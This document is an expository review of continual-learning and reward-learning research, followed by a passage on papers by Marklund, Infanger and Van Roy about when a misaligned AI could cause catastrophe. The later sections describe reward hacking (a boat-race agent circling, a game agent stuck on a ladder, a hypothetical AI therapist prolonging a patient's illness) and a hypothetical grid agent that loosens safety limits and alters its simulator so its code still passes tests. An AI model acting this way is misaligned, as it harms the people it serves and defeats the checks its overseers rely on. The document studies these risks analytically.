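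| Random Label CIFAR | Random labels on the same images | 1,200 | 400 | 50 |
| 5+1 CIFAR | Five new classes, then one new class, in turn | 2,500 or 500 | 10 for the larger sets | 30 |
| Continual ImageNet | Which two classes to tell apart | 1,200 | 10 | 500 |

The score for a task was the average accuracy over all batches in that task, so a network that learned quickly scored higher. If tasks are equally hard, falling scores mean the network is losing plasticity. On 5+1 CIFAR, Kumar and colleagues counted only the five-class tasks.

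Kumar and colleagues compared L2 Init with ordinary training and six other methods. Continual Backprop and ReDO reset units that contribute little. Shrink & Perturb shrinks the weights and adds noise. Concatenated ReLU and layer normalization change the network's design. The sixth method is ordinary L2 regularization. They tuned each method on three random seeds, then ran the best settings on ten new seeds.

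With the Adam optimizer, L2 Init was among the top three methods on all five problems and clearly the best on 5+1 CIFAR. It did at least as well as Continual Backprop on four of the five, and it has one setting to tune instead of several. Ordinary L2 completely prevented plasticity loss on Permuted MNIST and Continual ImageNet but did badly on the other three problems. Concatenated ReLU did very well on everything except 5+1 CIFAR, where its accuracy collapsed. With plain gradient descent, the networks lost less plasticity, and layer normalization beat L2 Init on 5+1 CIFAR. Kumar and colleagues used small networks, with fully connected layers of 100 units, so that limited capacity would make plasticity loss worse. L2 Init still worked with layers four times as wide and with two extra layers.

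Kumar and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, and the results support their explanation. When the penalty pulled the weights toward new random values at every step, the method did much worse, and the network lost its plasticity on Random Label MNIST and 5+1 CIFAR. The new random values average out to zero, so this variant is close to ordinary L2 with added noise. Apparently the penalty has to pull the weights toward fixed values. Penalizing absolute differences instead of squared ones worked nearly as well as the original method.

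L2 Init does nothing to preserve old skills. In a series of 20 Permuted MNIST tasks, its accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 63.4 points by the end. With elastic weight consolidation, a method that holds weights near the values they had after earlier tasks, the drop was 39.0 points. But L2 Init had higher average accuracy during training, 81.1% against 75.8%. By the monograph's standard, L2 Init did better, since the old tasks never came back.

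### What later studies found

L2 Init has since become a common baseline. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) and *NeuMoSync* (2026) compare their own methods with it. *NeuMoSync* also combines it with EWC, which loses a lot of plasticity on its own. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) pairs it with different activation functions, and *Plasticine* (2025) includes it in a software toolkit for reinforcement learning, an area that Kumar and colleagues had left for future work.

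*Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) gives independent evidence that L2 Init works. The experiment used a ResNet-18, a much larger network than those in the original experiments, and an untuned λ of 0.01. L2 Init sped up continued training of an existing network more than it sped up training from scratch, and ordinary L2 was less effective. A wide range of λ values gave similar results.

Kumar and colleagues had found that a λ of 0.01 worked best across the problems on which they varied λ, but in *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) the chosen values ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01 depending on the network, so 0.01 isn't a safe choice everywhere. Rankings of methods also change with the set-up. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), which did not test L2 Init, ordinary L2 failed on Continual ImageNet, one of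 the two problems on which Kumar and colleagues had found it worked perfectly.

Networks may not need such a penalty. In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) stored past data and processed them with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Plasticity loss disappeared in their regression, classification and policy-evaluation tasks without any regularization. The five problems above switch tasks abruptly, unlike many real data streams. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) compares gradual with abrupt change on standard benchmarks.

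### Separating goals from beliefs

Both continual learning papers assume that the designer has already written a reward function. Writing one is easy for electricity prices, but hard for most things people want from a robot or an assistant. Developers therefore often show people two short stretches of behavior, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the answers. To fit it, they need a model of how people choose.

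The usual model of how people choose between partial trajectories, or stretches of behavior, gives each one a score. A person picks partial trajectory h over h′ with probability 1/(1 + e^{−d}), where d is the score of h minus the score of h′. If the scores are equal, the person picks h 50% of the time. If h scores 3 higher, the person picks it about 95% of the time. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) ask what the score should be.

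In their example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. Suppose the grid is a row of seven cells, with the robot in the second cell from the left and the treasure in the rightmost cell. Each step has a reward of -1. In trajectory A the robot moves one cell left, and in trajectory B it moves two cells right. One person believes there is a wall at the left end. Another believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. The table leaves out the reward for the treasure, which is the same in every case.

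| Score | Formula | Believes in the wall | Believes in wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) | A −1, B −2 | A −1, B −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q\*(s_t, a_t) − V\*(s_t)] | A −2, B 0 | A 0, B −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T) | A −7, B −5 | A −2, B −5 |

Partial return adds up the rewards along the way. It favors A whatever the person believes, because A is shorter. Cumulative advantage adds up how much each action falls short of the best one. This shortfall is the gap between V\*, the value of a state under the best policy, and Q\*, the value of taking a particular action first and then following that policy. Bootstrapped return adds up the rewards plus V(s_T), the future reward that the person expects from the final state. Under either cumulative advantage or bootstrapped return, the first person prefers B and the second prefers A, as one would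 expect.

What a robot learns from the choices depends on which score it uses. Suppose there is a wall and the robot knows it, but the person believes the grid wraps around and picks A. A robot that uses cumulative advantage assumes the person knows about the wall too. It can explain the choice only by a large reward at the left end, so it learns the wrong goal. A robot that uses bootstrapped return can attribute the choice to a high value V at the left end. With enough comparisons, it can separate r from V, discard V, and plan with r and its own knowledge of the grid. Separating r from V also distinguishes what a person wants for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. For example, a chess player may prefer games in which the opponent's queen falls, but only because capturing it helps them win.

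### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation is possible under two axioms about two kinds of preference. The relation ⪰ represents what the person really wants and ranks lotteries, which are probability distributions over infinite futures. The relation ⪰∂ ranks partial trajectories, which are all that a person can realistically compare.

The first axiom is that some reward function r expresses ⪰. This means that ℓ ⪰ ℓ′ exactly when

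lim_{γ↑1} (E_ℓ[Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t)] − E_ℓ′[Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t)]) ≥ 0,

where γ is a discount on later rewards that shrinks away as γ approaches 1. In words, the person prefers the future with the higher average reward, and temporary gains break ties.

The second axiom links the two relations: people prefer one partial trajectory to another when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. They imagine this future using some policy π and transition probabilities P, so h ⪰∂ h′ exactly when ℙ_{π,P}(·|h) ⪰ ℙ_{π,P}(·|h′). In the imagined future, the long-run share of time in each state must not depend on where the robot starts.

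The theorem draws two conclusions:

1. Some pair (r, V) expresses ⪰∂, so that h ⪰∂ h′ exactly when Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T) is at least as large for h as for h′.
2. For every pair (r, V) that expresses ⪰∂, the function r expresses ⪰.

The second conclusion means that any reward function that fits all of a person's choices in this way also captures the person's goals, even if the beliefs behind V are false. The proof subtracts from r the average reward the person expects in the long run. The person's beliefs affect this average, but it is the same in every state, so subtracting it doesn't change which futures rank higher.

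The theorem still assumes a lot about people. It assumes that their goals fit a reward function over states and actions they can see. It also assumes that they have a fixed belief about how the future unfolds, which they don't revise when they watch a robot bump into a wall. Finally, they must believe that nothing in a partial trajectory changes the long run, which excludes anyone who thinks an early mistake could permanently break the robot. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to people who are uncertain and learn from what they see, and to goals that depend on more than the observed state.

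The bootstrapped model also works if people choose by partial return, since partial return is the case where V is zero everywhere. If they choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs about the environment, none of the three models reliably recovers their goals.

### Two simulated people on a grid

To see how much data the method needs, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people on a 5 by 5 grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, so the true reward was 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere. Both expected the robot to make progress 90% of the time and otherwise stay put. One believed the walls were solid, and the other believed the grid wrapped around, which made every corner look valuable. Each compared pairs of short random trajectories and chose according to the bootstrapped return, with the usual randomness. Marklund and Van Roy removed trajectories that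 ended in the same state, because the values would cancel out and make the problem easier.

The learning program recovered the shared reward function from either person's choices. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the root mean squared error to 0.1, compared with an error of 0.2 from giving every cell a reward of 0. Multiplying one person's values by 2, 4 or 8 made learning much slower because the values then outweighed the rewards. Showing only trajectories with the same final state sped up learning.

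The simulation used fifteen thousand comparisons, which is a lot for 25 cells, and no human subjects. The simulated people chose by exactly the rule that the learning program assumed, so the simulation tests the program but not whether real people follow that rule. For evidence about real people, Marklund and Van Roy point to a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and co-authors, in which reward functions fitted with partial return included rewards that people expected later. This suggests that people look ahead when they choose, but not that they do so in the way the bootstrapped model describes.

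## A theory of how misaligned AI could cause catastrophe, 2025 to 2026

Marklund's next three papers, written with Alex Infanger and Van Roy, are about what a capable agent does when its reward function is wrong. On a personal home page, Marklund describes the goal as a theory of the conditions under which misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, and expects it to take three or four papers.

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high proxy reward by doing something its designer didn't want. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) introduces the idea with King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold and loses his food, water and daughter. In a well-known software example, developers wanted an agent to finish laps of a boat race quickly, and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly.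 Most recorded cases are about as harmless as this one, and the three papers are about when reward hacking would be a disaster.

The US Army Research Office partly funded the earliest paper, and the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program supported Infanger. The Huxley Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute funded the other two papers.

### Treating means as ends

Marklund and Van Roy showed in 2024 how an agent could, in principle, separate what people want for its own sake from what they want only as a means. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) ask how much harm an agent does if it confuses the two. They built a small example in which the harm is more than slight, although an agent that gets some reward for useful steps might be expected to do a task much as a person would. They published the final version in 2026 in the alignment track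 of the AAAI-26 conference.

The example has three states, and in each the agent can choose "move" or "stay". The table uses a reward of M = 20 for the goal and a probability of ε = 0.01 of leaving the common state.

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Effect of "move" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | Reaches the instrumental state 1% of the time |
| Instrumental | −1 | 1 | Leads to the terminal state |
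| Terminal | 20 | 20 | Leads back to the common state |

"Stay" keeps the agent where it is, except in the terminal state, which it always has to leave. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one in each of the others. It collects a true reward of 20 − 1 = 19 over those 102 steps, an average of 19/102, or about 0.19, which is the highest any policy can achieve. The same behavior averages 21/102, or about 0.21, under the proxy. But an agent that stops at the instrumental state and stays there averages 1 under the proxy and −1 under the true reward, the lowest possible true average.

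The proxy is wrong about only one state, and by only 2 points. To measure this kind of error, Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from scale and a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV\*,

where r is the true reward and V\* is the value function under the best policy. Here the instrumental state has a value about 18.6 higher than the common state, because the goal is one step away. Mixing in 10% of V\* is enough to produce a proxy reward of about 1 there. The agent already gets stuck at slightly more than 6%. The tipping point is roughly 1/M + ε, so it gets closer to zero as the goal becomes more valuable and harder to return to. This is the content of their main theorem: for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the agent do as badly as possible.

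Such a proxy can come from ordinary reward learning. Suppose people choose by bootstrapped return, but the learning program models them as adding up only the rewards they see. If every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the reward at the start cancels out, and people choose by the value of the state where each step ends. The program records that value as reward, and with unlimited data it learns V\* plus a constant, which is complete conflation. In the three-state example, this leads to the worst outcome whenever M is above about 1.01. Comparing longer stretches of behavior gives a mixture of reward and value.

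An environment is prone to the problem when it has both states with high reward that the agent can't visit often and states with high value but well below average reward that it can visit often. Marklund and colleagues find both in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and co-authors trained an agent with a learned reward function. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key. Completing the level ended the game, so the agent could earn that reward only once, but it could stay at the top of the ladder indefinitely, and it did. Marklund and colleagues note that the learned reward in a video of the game is high as the agent climbs, which suggests conflation. But this is only one game, and they did not test the explanation by changing the reward function.

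They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. An AI that is rewarded each time a patient briefly resists, and that loses the patient after a cure, could keep arranging these brief successes forever. The developer would notice and fix this fault, but the repaired system might pursue another intermediate step instead of a cure.

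The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the authors expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real reward functions. Not every reward for progress is harmful, and they cite a 1999 method by Andrew Ng and co-authors for adding such rewards without changing which policies are best. The example is convincing evidence that a small error can be enough, but it can't show how often real environments meet the two conditions.

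### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) argues more broadly that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed consequentialist objective will tend to cause a catastrophe. An objective is consequentialist if it scores outcomes, whatever actions led to them. Such an objective lets a designer ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it also leaves the agent free to use methods that nobody thought to forbid.

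In their model, the designer specifies the proxy reward once, before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns everything about the environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. True rewards lie between −1 and 1. The spring 2026 version of the paper, which is the source of the formulas here, compares the agent's performance with two levels:

- The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe.
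- The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true reward when a fully capable agent optimizes a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to suit it. The standard deviation of the true reward in this case is σ̄.

Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which lies somewhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. Write q for V̄ + σ̄/2. Under assumptions discussed below, an agent can reach the threshold only if

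I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q))].

The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy r̂ contains about the true reward r\*. The designer has to supply at least that much. The factor in square brackets, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is roughly the information needed to specify one safe outcome, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

The other factor is 1/p, where p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy must in effect contain a list of safe outcomes, and the agent goes down the list until it reaches one it can bring about. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being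 possible, the list needs about a thousand entries.

For example, with V† = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the factor in brackets is about 2.33 and the bound is about 2.3 million bits. That is less than 0.3 megabytes, about as much as the plain text of a short novel. If all of it came from yes-or-no human choices, each providing at most one bit, the designer would need at least 2.3 million choices, which would be expensive but something a large company could afford.

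The conclusion that a safe objective needs a prohibitive amount of information therefore depends on far more extreme values. Lowering q does little at first, since the bracket is still only about 9 when q is one in a million. Lowering p matters much more. With p at one in a trillion and q back at 0.01, the bound is about 290 gigabytes.

Marklund and colleagues think the real numbers are this extreme or worse. They consider a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid, where an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracket measures the information needed to find a safe outcome, which can be much less than the information needed to write one down. If one outcome in a million is safe, finding one takes about 20 bits, no matter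 how long the record is. Finding one could take terabytes if nearly all records are unsafe, and nearly every terabyte of random data is noise. But a designer can rule out most noise with a short rule, and the theorem doesn't account for such rules.

### Similar outcomes and independent rewards

Short rules don't help because the theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. If you learn that one outcome is safe, you learn nothing about any other, even one that differs by a single entry in a log. The theorem also assumes that what the designer wants is independent of what is attainable. The independence of rewards is the weakest part of the argument, because real reward models are useful due to their ability to generalize from the examples that people have judged.

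Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly address it with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the attainability of a whole group, the chance that the agent can bring about some outcome in it.

They then argue that this is unlikely to help much. Suppose the environment has no randomness once the agent has chosen its policy, and outcomes in the same group are equally attainable. A group is then no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the bound is as large as before.

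The assumption of equal attainability is questionable. One possible group contains all records in which the grid runs normally for a year. The weather and many other factors determine which of those records are possible, but a capable agent could almost certainly produce one of them. The group's attainability is then close to 1, and with the earlier values the bound falls to about 2.3 bits. Human preferences are surely more complicated than this, and some groups that look safe will contain hidden disasters. Still, the size of the bound depends on how broadly preferences generalize, which the paper leaves to future work to treat more fully.

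### Limited capability and continued learning

Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behavior is safe, and the danger comes from competence. For example, if a competent grid agent earns proxy reward for fewer outages, it might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted.

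This suggests making the agent less capable, and a further theorem, which the authors call Goldilocks' Law, supports the idea. The agent now chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximize

λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P‖P₀),

where P₀ chooses at random among the best uninformed policies, D measures how far P has moved from P₀, and λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the agent's performance is exactly V₀. Raising λ slightly shifts probability toward policies that score well on the proxy. If the proxy is even weakly related to the true reward, performance can rise above V₀. The theorem states that for any limit on information, however tight, some proxy and some positive λ achieve this, as long as the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in reality.

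Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version or stop training early. But the theorem guarantees only some improvement, which could be tiny. It also gives no way to find the right λ, and too much pressure brings back the original problem.

Marklund and colleagues would prefer a solution that doesn't give up capability, and they suggest having the agent keep learning human preferences while it works. The designer could correct the agent after seeing what it does, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could pick up evidence about human wishes from its surroundings. Their lower bound assumes a fixed objective, so it doesn't cover such an agent, but they have not shown that continued learning would prevent a catastrophe. They also leave open how far the argument applies to systems that developers freeze after training,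 since those systems don't explicitly optimize an objective during use.

### A new definition of catastrophe

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy changed their definition from the early version of the March paper. They call the earlier definition problematic because it relies on facts about the environment that are not obvious. Whether the primordial value is a disaster depends on what a capable agent with an unrelated goal would do. The March inequality still holds mathematically, but the change weakens the reason for calling performance below its threshold a catastrophe.

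| | March paper, spring 2026 version | November paper |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless level | Contemporary value V₀: the best policy chosen without information | Baseline value V∅: no agent in use |
| Disastrous level | Primordial value V̄: full optimization of an unrelated reward | Orthogonal value V⊥: a simple course of events unrelated to human wishes |
| Catastrophe | Below V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀ | At or below ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅ |

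The new definition starts from the state of the world when the agent becomes available. Baseline value is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, if nobody deploys the agent. Anything lower is harmful, but a robot that knocks over a vase is not a catastrophe, so the definition also needs a scale. For the other end of it, the authors take a sequence of states that is independent of the true reward and has the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program describes. Its expected total reward is the orthogonal value. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

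V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

At η = 1, the agent has in effect undone everything that made the world better for people than an arbitrary one. The authors don't use the worst possible outcome as the lower end, because only a malicious agent would aim for it. They compare misaligned AI to people who cut down a rainforest, which is terrible for the animals but not as bad as deliberately torturing them.

They calculate both values for a 48 by 48 grid that wraps around at the edges. Reward is highest near one random cell and lowest near another. Human activity has already brought the state fairly close to the good cell. Without an agent, it moves the state one step closer 80% of the time. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favorable starting point and 3.7 from further improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, because a path unrelated to the reward is as likely to pass near the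 bad cell as the good one. An agent with an expected total of 3.9 or less would therefore be 0.5-catastrophic.

A bad path across a grid is not a catastrophe, so the authors turn to the game Minecraft, in which a player has spent a long time building a city. The world has a billion cells, each containing one of 440 kinds of block. In Python, an expression of 12 symbols describes the uniform distribution, which makes every arrangement of blocks equally likely. A random arrangement almost certainly contains no parks or sophisticated buildings. Another very simple distribution fills the whole world with air, which also destroys the city. The authors argue that no program of 12 symbols could describe a city worth having, so the simplest distribution must be about as bad as these two. By the same reasoning, that distribution is very unlikely to produce a city that the player detests.

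This argument is informal, and it depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the player's ideal city, and the simplest distribution might then be the best. Marklund and colleagues call such languages pathological and expect the result to be the same in all common languages as in Python. That seems right for Minecraft, but they have no general proof, and they list as an open question why simple states tend to be undesirable.

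An agent design can also count as beneficial under this definition despite a serious risk, because performance is an average over everything the designer is uncertain about. Suppose the baseline value is 10 and the orthogonal value is 0. A design with a 10% chance of destroying everything, for a score of 0, and a 90% chance of scoring 20 has an expected score of 18. This is above the baseline, so the design counts as beneficial.

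Marklund lists the November paper as the first in the planned sequence and the March paper under other work. The November paper gives a way to measure catastrophe but contains no theorem about when AI would cause one.

### Whether catastrophe is likely

All three authors take the risk seriously. In the March paper, they expect people to build superintelligent systems at some point, and they hope that precise mathematics will make it easier to judge how worried to be. They also acknowledge considerable disagreement, citing among other work a 2023 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, *AI is easy to control*, and a public debate from the same year in which Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun argued against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark.

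Arguments of this kind may overstate the danger. Reward hacking has mostly been harmless so far, and developers can usually fix it once they see it. They also don't pick reward functions at random, so the existence of a disastrous one is little evidence of what training will produce. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch any particular failure, but reply that there are too many possible failures to list in advance, and that a method which works in one study may fail under harder conditions. These are good reasons not to rely on patches, but they don't establish how probable a catastrophe is.

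A related paper by other researchers shows the gap between possible and probable disaster most clearly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) assume that training guarantees close agreement between an agent's values and human values, and ask whether a disaster is still possible. In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railroad junction. It agrees with people about three of the four settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. For worlds that vary continuously, Cross and colleagues prove that such a case remains possible unless agreement is perfect. Their proof adds a spike to the human value function at the worst state, so narrow that tests almost never land on it, although a strong enough optimizer will find it.

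Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, and that the proxy in their proof is not a natural one. Like Marklund and colleagues, they favor limiting optimization, for example by using a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of its possible actions instead of always taking the best.

The objection about mere existence is weaker against the March bound, because under that bound's assumptions every proxy with too little information, including the natural ones, leads to catastrophic performance on average. The dispute there is whether those assumptions resemble real preferences. Cross and colleagues say that estimating the probability of catastrophe in their own model would require a distribution over the value functions that training produces. A distribution that favors simple functions is an obvious choice, but they note that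 any given function could then have almost any probability, depending on which abstract computer is used to define "simple".
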